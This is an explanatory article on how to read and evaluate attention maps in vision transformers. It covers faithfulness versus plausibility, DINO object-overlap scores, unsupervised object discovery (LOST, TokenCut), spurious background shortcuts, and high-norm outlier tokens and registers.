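One shipwreck is weak evidence, because a wreck differs from an ordinary boat in more than the missing water. Horse pictures give a cleaner test of the same model. About a fifth of them had a copyright tag near the bottom left. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer classified it as a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

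### From "outlines the object" to "uses the object"

Most misreadings of attention maps come from one short argument. Written out in full for a picture of a dog, it runs:

1. The map is bright over the dog.
2. Where the map is bright, the head draws information from the token at that place.
3. The tokens over the dog carry information about the dog.
4. The model's output depends on that information. (This premise needs separate evidence.)
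5. So the model uses the dog to reach its answer.

Anyone can see where an attention map is bright. Researchers can measure value vectors to see whether the head draws information from the bright regions, and train probes to see whether the tokens there describe the dog. These checks don't establish that the output depends on that information. To test that, researchers have to change the dog in the image, or the information about it inside the network, and see whether the output changes.

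In practice, two models can produce heatmaps that match an object's shape equally well and still depend on the object to quite different degrees. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared convolutional networks and vision transformers on about 26,000 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object masks. On the test images, they added noise to either the object or the background and measured how much accuracy fell. They also measured how much each model's heatmaps overlapped with the masks. The average overlap was similar across models, but their relative sensitivity to object and background differed widely.

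These heatmaps came from GradCAM, which uses gradients rather than attention weights, so the finding applies to attention maps only by analogy. The heatmaps still had some use. In the images where they aligned worst with the object, Moayeri and colleagues found models relying on water to identify ships, and on branches and bird feeders to identify birds.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can attend to the right region and still give the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that their deeper layers attend more to the region containing the evidence than to other regions, whether the answer is right or wrong. In an example from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo but answered that there were four.

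A model can attend to the right region and still give the wrong answer. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the region had no effect on the output, because a model counting circles can use them and still miscount. A better test would be to erase the circles one at a time and see whether the answer changes.

Even when a test shows that a model's prediction depends on the dog in an image, saying that the model "uses the dog" doesn't explain how. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". An ordinary CLS heatmap can't distinguish between classes, because the network computes its attention weights before any class scores, so every class shares the same map.

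### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Two terms from work on language models are useful here. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their worst case is a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that someone will reoffend.

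They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer, so an explanation can help its users without being faithful.

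Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also exclude human-provided labels, because these reflect what the model should do rather than what it does. By that reasoning, overlap with an object mask measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, which concerns what the model's output depends on.

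Research on images often blurs this distinction. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) traces a family of metrics to the intuition that an accurate explanation must favour the foreground object. One is the pointing game, which counts how often the pixel rated most relevant falls on the object. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game as a measure of fidelity, alongside tests that remove pixels. For the classifier that relied on water, the pointing game would score a false map that highlighted the boat above a faithful one that highlighted the water.

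*Token Transformation Matters* (2024) asks for explanations that highlight "the object that the model uses to make the decision", which assumes that the model uses the object. The paper's maps score 64.2 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 36.4 for raw attention. They outline objects much better, but evidence of faithfulness has to come from the paper's separate tests of how the highlighted pixels affect the predicted probabilities.

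Individual pictures are even weaker evidence. Chung, Won and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared attention maps with two other methods on medical images. They warn that good or bad examples of any of the three are easy to cherry-pick, and that comparison with regions marked by experts can mislead when a model relies on spurious correlations.

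Tests of faithfulness also have problems. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which researchers can test by erasing parts. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes without the highlighted parts, and sufficiency measures how well the model does with only those parts. Both work best if the parts contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe but don't endorse. If a dog's head and body are each enough for the answer "dog", erasing only one changes nothing, even though the model uses both.

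*HiLRP* (2026) reports this difficulty in practice. Its vision models were so robust that masking a highly rated region barely changed the prediction. Faithfulness Correlation, a widely used score, gave only noise for every method, so a poor score on such a model is weak evidence against the map.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. An attention map might then explain a model's answers fairly well on photographs of single animals but poorly on photographs of crowded streets.

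## Attention on the object and attention on the background

DINO's attention maps are the best-known evidence that a vision transformer can learn to pick out objects without labels showing where they are. Caron and colleagues measured this on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. To compare the maps with these outlines, they first converted each map from a range of brightness values into a mask that marks every patch as object or background.

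### From a DINO map to a score

The mask comes from one head in the last layer. The procedure sorts the weights that CLS gives to the patches and marks patches, starting with the largest weight, until the marked ones hold 60% of the attention. A head that concentrates on a small area might need only 20 of the 196 patches to reach 60%, while a head that spreads its attention evenly needs 118. (An appendix to the DINO paper gives the threshold as 80% for the same scores, so the exact setting is uncertain.)

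The score is the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union (IoU):

J = |mask ∩ object| / |mask ∪ object|

If the object covers 40 patches, the mask covers 50 and they share 30, the union has 60 patches and J is 0.5. Papers usually multiply this by 100. For ViT-Small, Caron and colleagues found:

| Patch size | Untrained | Supervised | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
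| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

The supervised network does only slightly better than one with random weights, and DINO does far better than both. Halving the patch size didn't raise the score.

Similar training methods give similar results. DINO still scored 45.1 without the small crops, and three other self-supervised methods, MoCo-v2 (46.3), SwAV (46.8) and BYOL (47.8), scored slightly higher than the full version of DINO. All of these methods learn by comparing altered versions of the same images.

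The last layer is also a poor place to judge a supervised network. Walmer and colleagues applied the 60% threshold at every layer of their six models and scored the best head in each layer against outlines from another dataset, PartImageNet. In all six, the scores levelled off around layers 3 to 6. MAE and BEiT scored about as well as DINO. The supervised model and CLIP had much worse maps than the others in the late layers, but more comparable ones in the early and middle layers. So a supervised network has heads partway through that pick out the object, but the usual last-layer picture doesn't show them.

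### Finding objects by comparing patches

A CLS map uses one row of the attention matrix. LOST, the method that Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, introduced, ignores that row and compares the patches with one another. It takes the key vectors from DINO's last layer, joins the keys of all heads into one long vector per patch, and proceeds as follows:

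1. Link two patches if the dot product of their vectors is zero or more.
2. Choose the patch with the fewest links as the "seed".
3. Take the 100 patches with the fewest links and keep those that are linked to the seed.
4. Mark every patch whose dot products with these kept patches add up to zero or more.
5. Draw a box around the connected region that contains the seed.

The second step assumes that patches of an object resemble one another more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less of the image than the background does. In a photo of a dog on grass, a dog patch then has fewer links than a grass patch because the dog covers fewer patches.

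TokenCut, from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, uses the same keys but considers all the links at once. Two patches have a link of strength 1 if their cosine similarity is at least 0.2, and a negligible 0.00001 otherwise. The method then looks for the split into two groups, A and B, that minimises

Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B) / C(A, V) + C(A, B) / C(B, V)

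Here C adds up the strengths of the links between two groups, and V is the set of all patches. Counting only the links between A and B would favour cutting off a single odd patch, because one patch has few links. Dividing by each group's total links penalises such a cut.

Finding the exact minimum is hard, so TokenCut solves an easier problem that allows each patch any real number y instead of a group label:

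(D − E) y = λ D y

E is the matrix of link strengths between patches, and D is a diagonal matrix containing each patch's total link strength. The solution with the smallest λ gives every patch the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The next solution gives the two groups different numbers, and TokenCut splits the patches at the average of those numbers. It takes the group containing the largest absolute value as the foreground and keeps the connected region around the patch with that value.

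This choice of side also favours the smaller group. Under the equation, the values of y, weighted by each patch's links, must sum to zero. Suppose 40 object patches are all linked to one another, as are 156 background patches, with almost no links between the groups. The object then has 40² = 1,600 links and the background 156² = 24,336, so the object's values must be about 15 times as large to balance the sum. If the dog filled most of the picture, the same calculation would select the background. Siméoni and colleagues report this failure for LOST.

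Both papers measure success with CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with a hand-drawn box. They compare their methods with DINO-seg, which draws a box from the CLS map of DINO's best head. All three methods use ViT-S/16.

| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-seg | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

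DINO-seg may be a weaker baseline than it needs to be. As Siméoni and colleagues describe it, the method marks the top 60% of patches, which always cover at least as large an area as the patches holding 60% of the attention. Still, TokenCut's wide lead suggests that DINO's patch vectors contain more information about the object's extent than one head's CLS map shows.

Wang and colleagues call their final picture an attention map, although it contains no attention weights. A clean outline from DINO in a paper may therefore come from similarities between keys.

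LOST's score on VOC 2007 fell from 61.9 to 50.5 when it used values instead of keys, and to 30.8 when it used queries. On the keys of a supervised transformer, it scored only 16.9. LOST depends on object and background keys having negative dot products, which Siméoni and colleagues observed in DINO, so a supervised network could score poorly and still have information about objects.

### Grouping, selection and gaze

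The success of LOST and TokenCut raises the question of what self-attention does. Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that it groups similar patches rather than selecting salient ones, even though the word "attention" suggests selection. A person looking at one red apple in a bowl of green ones would notice the red one, but a mechanism that matches patches by similarity would link the green apples to one another and give the red one no special treatment.

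Grouping explains much of the attention on both objects and backgrounds. If a head links similar patches, a query on a dog will produce a map that outlines the dog, whether or not the dog matters to the task. The same head will outline the lawn for a query on the lawn. Pan and colleagues found that early layers mostly link similar tokens, which fits this account, but they also found that deeper layers increasingly link tokens with different features.

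The grouping argument is harder to apply to CLS, because CLS has no patch of its own to compare with the others. Training can shape its query to match whatever keys help with the task, which is closer to selection. Grouping and selection can also work together. If the keys of a dog's patches are alike, a query that matches one of them will match them all, so CLS will attend to the whole group.

One variant of LOST seems to count against pure grouping in the last layer, but its lower score may be due more to LOST's threshold than to attention. When Siméoni and colleagues chose the seed using the product of queries and keys, as attention does, instead of key-to-key similarity, the score fell to 30.7. LOST draws its links at a threshold of zero, which has no special meaning for query-key scores. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores could change every link but would leave the query's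 attention weights unchanged.

Attention maps can also be compared with predictions of human gaze. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) used attention maps to guide an artificial gaze (a saccade is a quick jump of the eye) and compared DINO's maps with those of UNISAL, a model trained to predict where people look. DINO was the better guide overall, but it used a larger portion of the image. UNISAL tends to produce one smooth peak, while DINO's heads can highlight several separate regions.

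Part of DINO's advantage may come from revealing more of the picture, which gives the classifier more information. The comparison also uses a model of gaze rather than people's recorded eye movements. Still, it gives a reason to expect DINO's attention and human gaze to differ. A person looking at a portrait tends to return to the eyes, while a network that has to match different crops of the portrait can also benefit from the hat and the collar.

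### What an overlap score has to beat

An overlap score of 45.9 means little until we know what a map with no knowledge of the image would get. For a random mask that covers a share m of the image and an object that covers a share a, the expected score is roughly

J ≈ am / (a + m − am)

With m = 0.6, this gives scores of 5, 22 and 52 for objects that cover 5%, 26% and 80% of the image. The untrained network's 22.0 is therefore about what evenly spread attention would score if a typical object covered a quarter of the image. The same score would be high for a dataset of distant birds but low for one of close-up portraits, where the object fills much more of the image.

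Large objects are common in some datasets. In *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues found that hand-drawn boxes cover more than 160 of the 196 patches in 11,221 of the roughly 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Almost any bright spot in an attention map of these images falls inside a box, so they excluded the images from their experiments.

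Comparison with an untrained network controls for object size and for anything the architecture produces by itself. It doesn't control for photographers' tendency to centre objects, because a network can learn that tendency only through training. Suppose an object fills a centred square with sides half as long as the image's. A fixed guess of a centred square with sides 0.6 times as long as the image's then has an intersection over union of 0.25 / 0.36, or 69%, without using the image at all. If the object moves left by a quarter of the image's width, the same guess still scores 33%.

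This matters because some heads in trained models do attend mainly to the centre of the image. Walmer and colleagues saw a central blob in DINO and MoCo, and *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averaged DINOv2's attention maps over ImageNet and found heads that focus mainly on the central region. The scores for DINO, supervised and untrained networks were reported without a centre guess for comparison. A simple baseline is to score each map against the object outline from a different photograph. The overlap that remains comes from the usual size and position of objects, and only the additional overlap with the correct outline can come from the content of the image.

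The choice of head also inflates scores. DINO's ViT-Small has six heads in its last layer, and Siméoni and colleagues reported the CorLoc of each on VOC 2007: 25.9, 36.2, 32.1, 21.6, 45.8 and 35.5. The average is 33, but papers report the 45.8 from the best head, which someone had to identify using the hand-drawn boxes.

The selection is fairly harmless here because the same head was also the best on VOC 2012 and COCO. Siméoni and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, choosing for each image the box that agreed best with the boxes from the other five heads. This scored 46.1, 47.6 and 40.8 on the three datasets, about the same as the best head.

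Using the correct answer to choose the best head separately for each image greatly inflates the score. If six heads each had an independent 20% chance of a correct box, at least one would be correct in 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% of images. *evaluate segmentation*, a public script for scoring attention masks, works in a similar way, giving each object the highest Jaccard score among a set of masks, apparently one per head. Such scores aren't comparable with scores from one fixed head, and an untrained network is a fair baseline only if it is scored the same way.

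Most of these concerns do not undermine DINO's advantage over the supervised network, since object sizes are the same for both and the gap is large. It is less clear how much of the 24-point gap between DINO and an untrained network comes from locating the particular object and how much comes from favouring the centre.

### When the patch most like CLS is background

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, tell a less flattering story about the same kinds of model. They compare the final vector of each patch, x_p, with the final CLS vector, and call the cosine similarity the patch score:

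S_p = (x_p · x_CLS) / (|x_p| |x_CLS|)

Convolutional networks such as ResNet have no CLS token, so the average of all patch features takes its place. The second measure, Point-in-Box, is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's bounding box. The evaluation uses ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object.

| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
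|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| Image-text matching | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Another table in the paper gives 44.5 for DINO's ViT. Adding registers, which are extra tokens without image content, removes unusually long patch vectors, but it didn't improve the score. DINO's ViT also scores low, even though it has no such vectors. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that long vectors aren't the root cause of the problem.

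Shi and colleagues call their explanation "lazy aggregation". A label such as "dog" applies to the whole image and doesn't indicate which patches show the dog. Most patches usually show background, and attention lets every patch draw on every other. They argue that the network can therefore reduce its training error most easily by spreading information about the dog into the many background tokens and assembling the summary from those.

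The main text gives no chance level for Point-in-Box, so it is hard to tell whether 42.7 is low. A random patch lands in the box with a probability equal to the box's share of the image. Kang and colleagues' count allows a rough estimate. If 22% of images have boxes that cover at least 82% of the patches, and the boxes in the others cover 30% on average (an assumption), a random patch would score about 42. The single-object images may differ somewhat, but a ViT's top patch may well fall on the object about as often as a random one, which would indicate no preference for either the object or the background.

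A chance level near 42 would also change how to interpret the training curves. Shi and colleagues tracked Point-in-Box while a ViT learned to classify, and it rose only from about 42 to 44. They conclude that information spreads into the background from the start of training. But a nearly flat curve at chance level could also mean that the top patch never had much to do with the object.

The full distribution of patch scores is better evidence of a background preference than Point-in-Box, which uses only the highest-scoring patch, so one stray background token can make an otherwise good map fail. In a supervised ViT-B/16, object patches cluster at lower scores and most high-scoring patches are background. Point-in-Box also shows little difference between DINO's ViT-Small and a supervised ViT-Small, although they scored 47.7 and 29.5 on a different test that turned patch scores into object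 masks.

### Does the network rely on the background?

The patch score contains no attention weights, so a high score does not necessarily show where the CLS token "looks", although Shi and colleagues describe it that way. Two vectors can be similar because one took information from the other, or because both took information from the same third source. For example, if CLS and a patch of sky both give most of their attention to the dog's head, they will end up with similar vectors even if CLS gives the sky no weight.

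When a model predicts from CLS alone, training does not directly constrain the final patch vectors or their similarity to CLS. For ResNet, each patch is compared with an average of the patches that includes the patch itself. This difference in what the score measures may explain part of the gap between 68.4 and 42.7.

The masking experiment tests dependence more directly. Shi and colleagues ranked the patches of each image by score, masked some of them in the input, and ran the network again. Masking the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of the image, did not reduce ViT-B/16's accuracy, and at some settings raised it by 1.2%. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% of patches cut accuracy by as much as 60%.

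They present the first result as support for the idea that the network relies on the background. Taken alone, that result suggests the opposite, because if masking the background leaves the answer unchanged, the answer doesn't depend on the background's pixels. The second result shows that the answer does depend on the low-scoring patches, which mostly show the object. In this model, then, the patch score is a poor guide to which parts of the image affect the output, and comes close to ranking them in reverse.

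Lazy aggregation can still be the right explanation if the network uses background tokens only as storage. A test of this would have to remove or replace a sky token in a late layer, after information about the dog has spread. Blanking the patch of sky in the input isn't enough, because the blank patch still has a token that can collect this information, as the sky token did.

Shi and colleagues also tried to weaken the two supposed causes. To restrict the spread of information, they replaced full attention in a ViT-Small with attention inside small windows:

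| Layers with windows | Accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| Layers 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

This is expected if background tokens come to resemble CLS through long-range attention. Using windows throughout lowers accuracy by over eight points, so distant patches evidently provide useful information as well. He and colleagues found that windows made heads worse at separating foreground from background. That seems to conflict with this result, but they measured the attention each patch receives, which doesn't necessarily change with the patch's similarity to CLS.

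To test the other cause, image-level labels, they enlarged the patches from 16 to 28 pixels, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44 to 52, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The experiment is evidence that the number of background tokens matters, but it is weaker evidence about the labels, which were just as coarse as before.

### Choosing which patches enter the summary

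Shi and colleagues propose a remedy, LaSt-ViT, that forms the network's summary vector during training by averaging patch values instead of using a token that attends to the patches. For each component, or channel, of the vector, the method selects the K patches it scores as most stable and averages their values in that channel. A patch can therefore contribute to some channels and not to others.

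To rate stability, the method treats a patch's vector as a signal that runs along the channels and smooths it with a filter that removes rapid changes. If x is the original value in a channel and x̂ the smoothed one, the stability is

S = x̂ / (|x̂ − x| + ε)

where ε prevents division by zero. The score is high when smoothing hardly changes the value. Shi and colleagues reason that object patches have more uniform meaning and therefore vary less from channel to channel.

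That reasoning is questionable, because the order of the channels in a network is arbitrary. Shuffling the channels, along with the weights that use them, leaves an ordinary network's output unchanged but would completely change the smoothed signal. Training a network with the filter can produce a channel order that suits the filter, so the method can work even if the reasoning about objects is wrong.

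The change in pooling improved results by the paper's own measures. Point-in-Box rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for models trained with labels, from 39.8 to 50.1 with captions and from 44.5 to 69.7 with DINO. A supervised ViT-Small's masks improved from 29.5 to 41.9, close to the 47.7 of an ordinary DINO model. If a change in pooling can do this, the poor outlines of supervised networks are due in good part to how the networks form the summary, and not only to labels.

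Some of the improvement in Point-in-Box may follow from the design, because the new summary is an average of selected patch values and will tend to resemble those patches. The tests on other tasks are more convincing. In locating objects, LaSt-ViT with DINO reached a CorLoc of 64.4 on VOC 2007, slightly above LOST's 61.9 but below the 68.8 of TokenCut, which the paper's comparison omits.

It is also unclear how much the filter contributes. In a test with a model trained on captions, average accuracy in labelling the pixels of VOC images (again measured by IoU) was 10.7 when the summary came from attention and 13.5 when it was the average of all 196 patches. Plain max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each channel, reached 71.9, and LaSt-ViT's best setting reached 75.9. Most of the gain on VOC came from letting a few patches determine each channel, although the filter made a larger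 relative difference on COCO, where it raised the score from 12.2 to 18.5. The stability formula favours large positive values because x̂ is in the numerator, which may be why max-pooling and LaSt-ViT behave alike.

### Shortcuts that come from the dataset

In lazy aggregation, which Shi and colleagues call a shortcut, the prediction still depends on the dog, wherever the network stores the information. The copyright tag on Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures was a true shortcut. The tag was correlated with horses in the training data, and changing the pooling can't remove that correlation.

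Kang and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind in ImageNet. Their method removes one patch token at a time from a correctly classified image and records how much the model's confidence in the right class changes:

z_k = |ŷ − ŷ₍₋ₖ₎|

Here ŷ is the confidence with all 196 tokens and ŷ₍₋ₖ₎ is the confidence without token k. Unlike blanking a patch, this removes the token without replacing it. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so masked regions have to be filled with something, which can create false evidence. In their examples, ResNet-50 classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball and a masked corgi as a doormat. Vision transformers classified the same images correctly when the masked tokens were left out.

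Two ratios then compare the tokens outside the object's box with those inside. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) divides the mean z outside by the mean z inside, and the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) does the same with the largest values. A ratio above 1 means that the tokens outside have more influence.

The A-TSI and M-TSI can disagree. Suppose the box contains 40 tokens with an average influence of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. Outside the box, 155 tokens have an influence of 0.002 each, and one token on a watermark has 0.30. The M-TSI is 6, but the A-TSI is only about 0.4, which looks safe because averaging dilutes the influence of the single watermark token.

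Kang and colleagues show ImageNet photographs in which the most influential tokens lie on a watermark instead of the object. They tested three versions of ViT-B/16, one supervised, one pretrained with DINO and one pretrained with MAE, and found that the training method had a significant effect on how much the models relied on such signals. Certain classes had many images that different models all classified from features outside the object's bounding box. Because these models were trained differently, the dataset is the more likely source of the shared fault.

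Removing tokens gives better evidence of dependence than a bright attention map, but a high M-TSI still needs interpretation. Because z is an absolute value, a token that hurt the prediction counts the same as one that helped it. Removing one patch of a large dog may change nothing, and a slight effect from removing a token elsewhere can then push the M-TSI above 1. An M-TSI of 2 could come from influences of 0.30 and 0.15, or from influences of 0.002 and 0.001, which are too small to matter much.

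Scoring by the box also means counting everything outside it as irrelevant. In a photograph of a tennis ball, the most influential token might lie on the racket. The racket is reasonable evidence for a tennis ball, but a token there would get the same score on the index as one on a watermark.

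## Tokens with abnormally large norms

DINOv2's features work well for estimating depth and labelling pixels, but poorly for finding objects with LOST. Darcet and colleagues measured a CorLoc of 35.3 on VOC 2007, below the 61.9 that Siméoni and colleagues had reported for the original DINO. Looking for the reason, they found a small number of patch tokens whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others.

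For a vector x with d components, the norm is

|x| = √(x_1² + x_2² + … + x_d²)

A few large components can dominate a vector's norm. If a vector has 1,000 components of size 1, its norm is about 32. Raising one component to 300 increases the norm to about 302 without changing the other 999. A vector with a larger norm therefore doesn't necessarily contain more information.

### Where the long vectors appear

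In the giant DINOv2 model, the distribution of token norms has two peaks. Most norms lie between 0 and 100, and a small group lies far above them. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by hand and found 2.37% of tokens above it, equivalent to about six patches on a 16 × 16 grid. They call these "high-norm" or "outlier" tokens. A Base-size model from the original DINO had none.

The outliers separate from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, from tiny to giant, only the three largest had them. Size can't be the only condition, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had outliers at Base size. The training objective also seems to matter. Darcet and colleagues saw no artefacts in a large MAE model, and suggest this is because its loss applies only to individual patches and doesn't require the model to summarise the image.

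*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers to particular MLPs, in layer 6 of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and layer 17 of the large DINOv2. A few neurons, fewer than 10 in OpenCLIP and fewer than 25 in DINOv2, were consistently very active at the outlier patches. The neurons examined in OpenCLIP write especially large values to certain components of the token, much as in the example with one component of 300.

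Outliers are more common near the borders of the image than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers' habit of centring the subject, which leaves plain background at the edges. They also found vertical stripes in the map of outlier positions, caused by the official DINOv2 code, which shrank the position embeddings from a 16 × 16 grid to a 7 × 7 grid during training without smoothing them first. Adding smoothing removed the stripes.

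### Three tests of what the tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each patch and its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before any attention had mixed the tokens. Patches that later became outliers were much more similar to their neighbours than other patches were, as a patch of clear sky would be.

They then trained linear probes to recover local information from the final tokens. One probe predicted the patch's position in the grid, with an accuracy of 41.7% for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for outliers. Another reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for outliers. The gap in reconstruction error matters more than its size suggests, because outliers tend to occur in uniform patches, such as sky, which should be the easiest to reconstruct since a single colour nearly describes them.

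However, each of these two probes seems to be a single linear model trained on all tokens, about 98% of which are ordinary. Outlier vectors differ from the rest in length and perhaps in direction, so a probe could fail on them even if they contained the same information in another form. A probe trained only on outliers would be a fairer test.

For the third test, Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image, either an outlier or an ordinary one, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on four of their fourteen datasets:

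| Dataset | Ordinary token | Outlier token | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

An outlier token is nearly as good as CLS for classifying aircraft and cars, while an ordinary token is of little use. On ImageNet, the outlier token is only three points better than the ordinary one. Jiang and colleagues found a larger gap in the large DINOv2, with accuracies of 84.5% for an outlier token, 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% for CLS. Ordinary tokens also score far higher on ImageNet than a 14-pixel square alone would allow, so they must also contain information from the rest of the image, though less than outliers do.

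### The storage hypothesis

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. If fifty patches show the same blue sky, the network loses little information by overwriting one of their tokens. In their view, this harms tasks that need every patch's own content, though it isn't bad in itself.

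The hypothesis combines three ideas: the network selects redundant patches, it discards their local content, and its later layers read the global information stored in them. The similarity test supports the first idea, but other patches can also become outliers. Jiang and colleagues made outliers appear at any patch they chose by changing where the responsible neurons were active.

Jiang and colleagues used this control in an experiment that gives better evidence of lost local content than the probes do. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph of an object when someone has written the name of something else on it. On about 1,000 such photographs, the text misled the model 50.5% of the time. When they moved the outliers onto the patches that showed the text, the rate fell to 7.5%. Painting over the text in the image gave almost the same rate, 7.6%. Turning a token into an outlier thus seems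 to remove most of its patch content's influence on the output.

Shi and colleagues regard high norms as a late symptom of lazy aggregation, the spread of information about the object into background tokens. When they changed how a supervised model forms its summary vector during training, the largest norms fell even though the model had no registers. This result and the absence of artefacts in MAE suggest that outliers are related to the demand for an image summary. They don't show which of the two accounts is right, because a network that forms its summary differently may also need less storage.

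### The 2026 reproduction

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested five claims from the original paper on publicly released models, including several models that Darcet and colleagues hadn't examined in detail. In the test of the claim about registers, registers removed the artefacts from DINOv2-G, the giant model. Results for the other four claims were mixed.

In DINOv2-L, the large model, the patch that dominates the attention map has an ordinary norm in the feature map, so the claim that artefacts are high-norm tokens failed for this model. This may be because the norms were measured after the last layer. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in that layer, which makes outliers hard to tell from other tokens, so they identified them one layer earlier. The last layer computes attention from the previous layer's output, so a token could enter it with a large norm,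 attract most of the attention, and leave with an ordinary norm. Comparing attention with the norms of the tokens entering the same layer would test this.

Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that large models have outliers and also found them in small ones, including OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S. OpenCLIP-B had larger norms than the much bigger OpenCLIP-H. Outliers therefore don't require more than 300 million parameters, but Darcet and colleagues had already reported them in Base models and named the training method as a likely factor.

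The link between outlier patches and redundancy was well supported in ordinary vision transformers. In DINOv2-G, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as other patches to lie in areas with little information. The pattern was similar in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, but reversed in DINOv2-S, which has no visible artefacts.

To test what the tokens contain, Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes on six models. Each cell gives the result for ordinary tokens first and for outliers second:

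| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.48 / 7.60 | 337 / 926 | 50.04 / 68.33 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05 / 19.18 | 383 / 522 | 55.61 / 57.00 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53 / 7.05 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.18 / 78.96 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76 / 8.19 | 573 / 984 | 59.22 / 69.48 |
| Swin-S | 19.44 / 13.38 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.12 / 76.16 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84 / 100.00 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.29 / 63.54 |

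For DINOv2-G, the gaps are in the same direction as in the original but larger, at 38 points instead of 19 for position accuracy and 18 points instead of 3 for ImageNet classification. DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B also have outliers that are better for classification and worse for reconstructing pixels.

The position results for these two smaller models are much less clear. The paper states that outliers did worse than ordinary tokens across tasks, but in its table OpenCLIP-B's outliers score higher (8.19% against 6.76%). In DeiT3-M the two kinds of token score almost the same, and the average distance from the correct position is smaller for outliers (3.88 against 4.29).

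A probe more often predicts the exact position from OpenCLIP-B's outliers, yet its average error of 6.38 is worse than the 5.35 it would get by always guessing the centre. This could happen if the outliers tend to appear in the same few places. The probe could then guess one of those places for each outlier, and would occasionally be right but otherwise far off. The fixed bright squares that Walmer and colleagues saw in CLIP make this explanation plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

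### Swin and PVT

Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers without a CLS token. They begin with many small patches and merge them in stages, much as convolutional networks reduce the size of an image.

In Swin-S, high-norm tokens cluster on coherent parts of the scene instead of forming isolated spots. They are slightly better than ordinary tokens for classifying the image and reconstructing pixels, so there is no sign that a summary has replaced local appearance in these tokens. PVT-b2's distribution of norms has two peaks, but its outliers are worse for classification than its ordinary tokens, and redundancy has no clear relation to either group.

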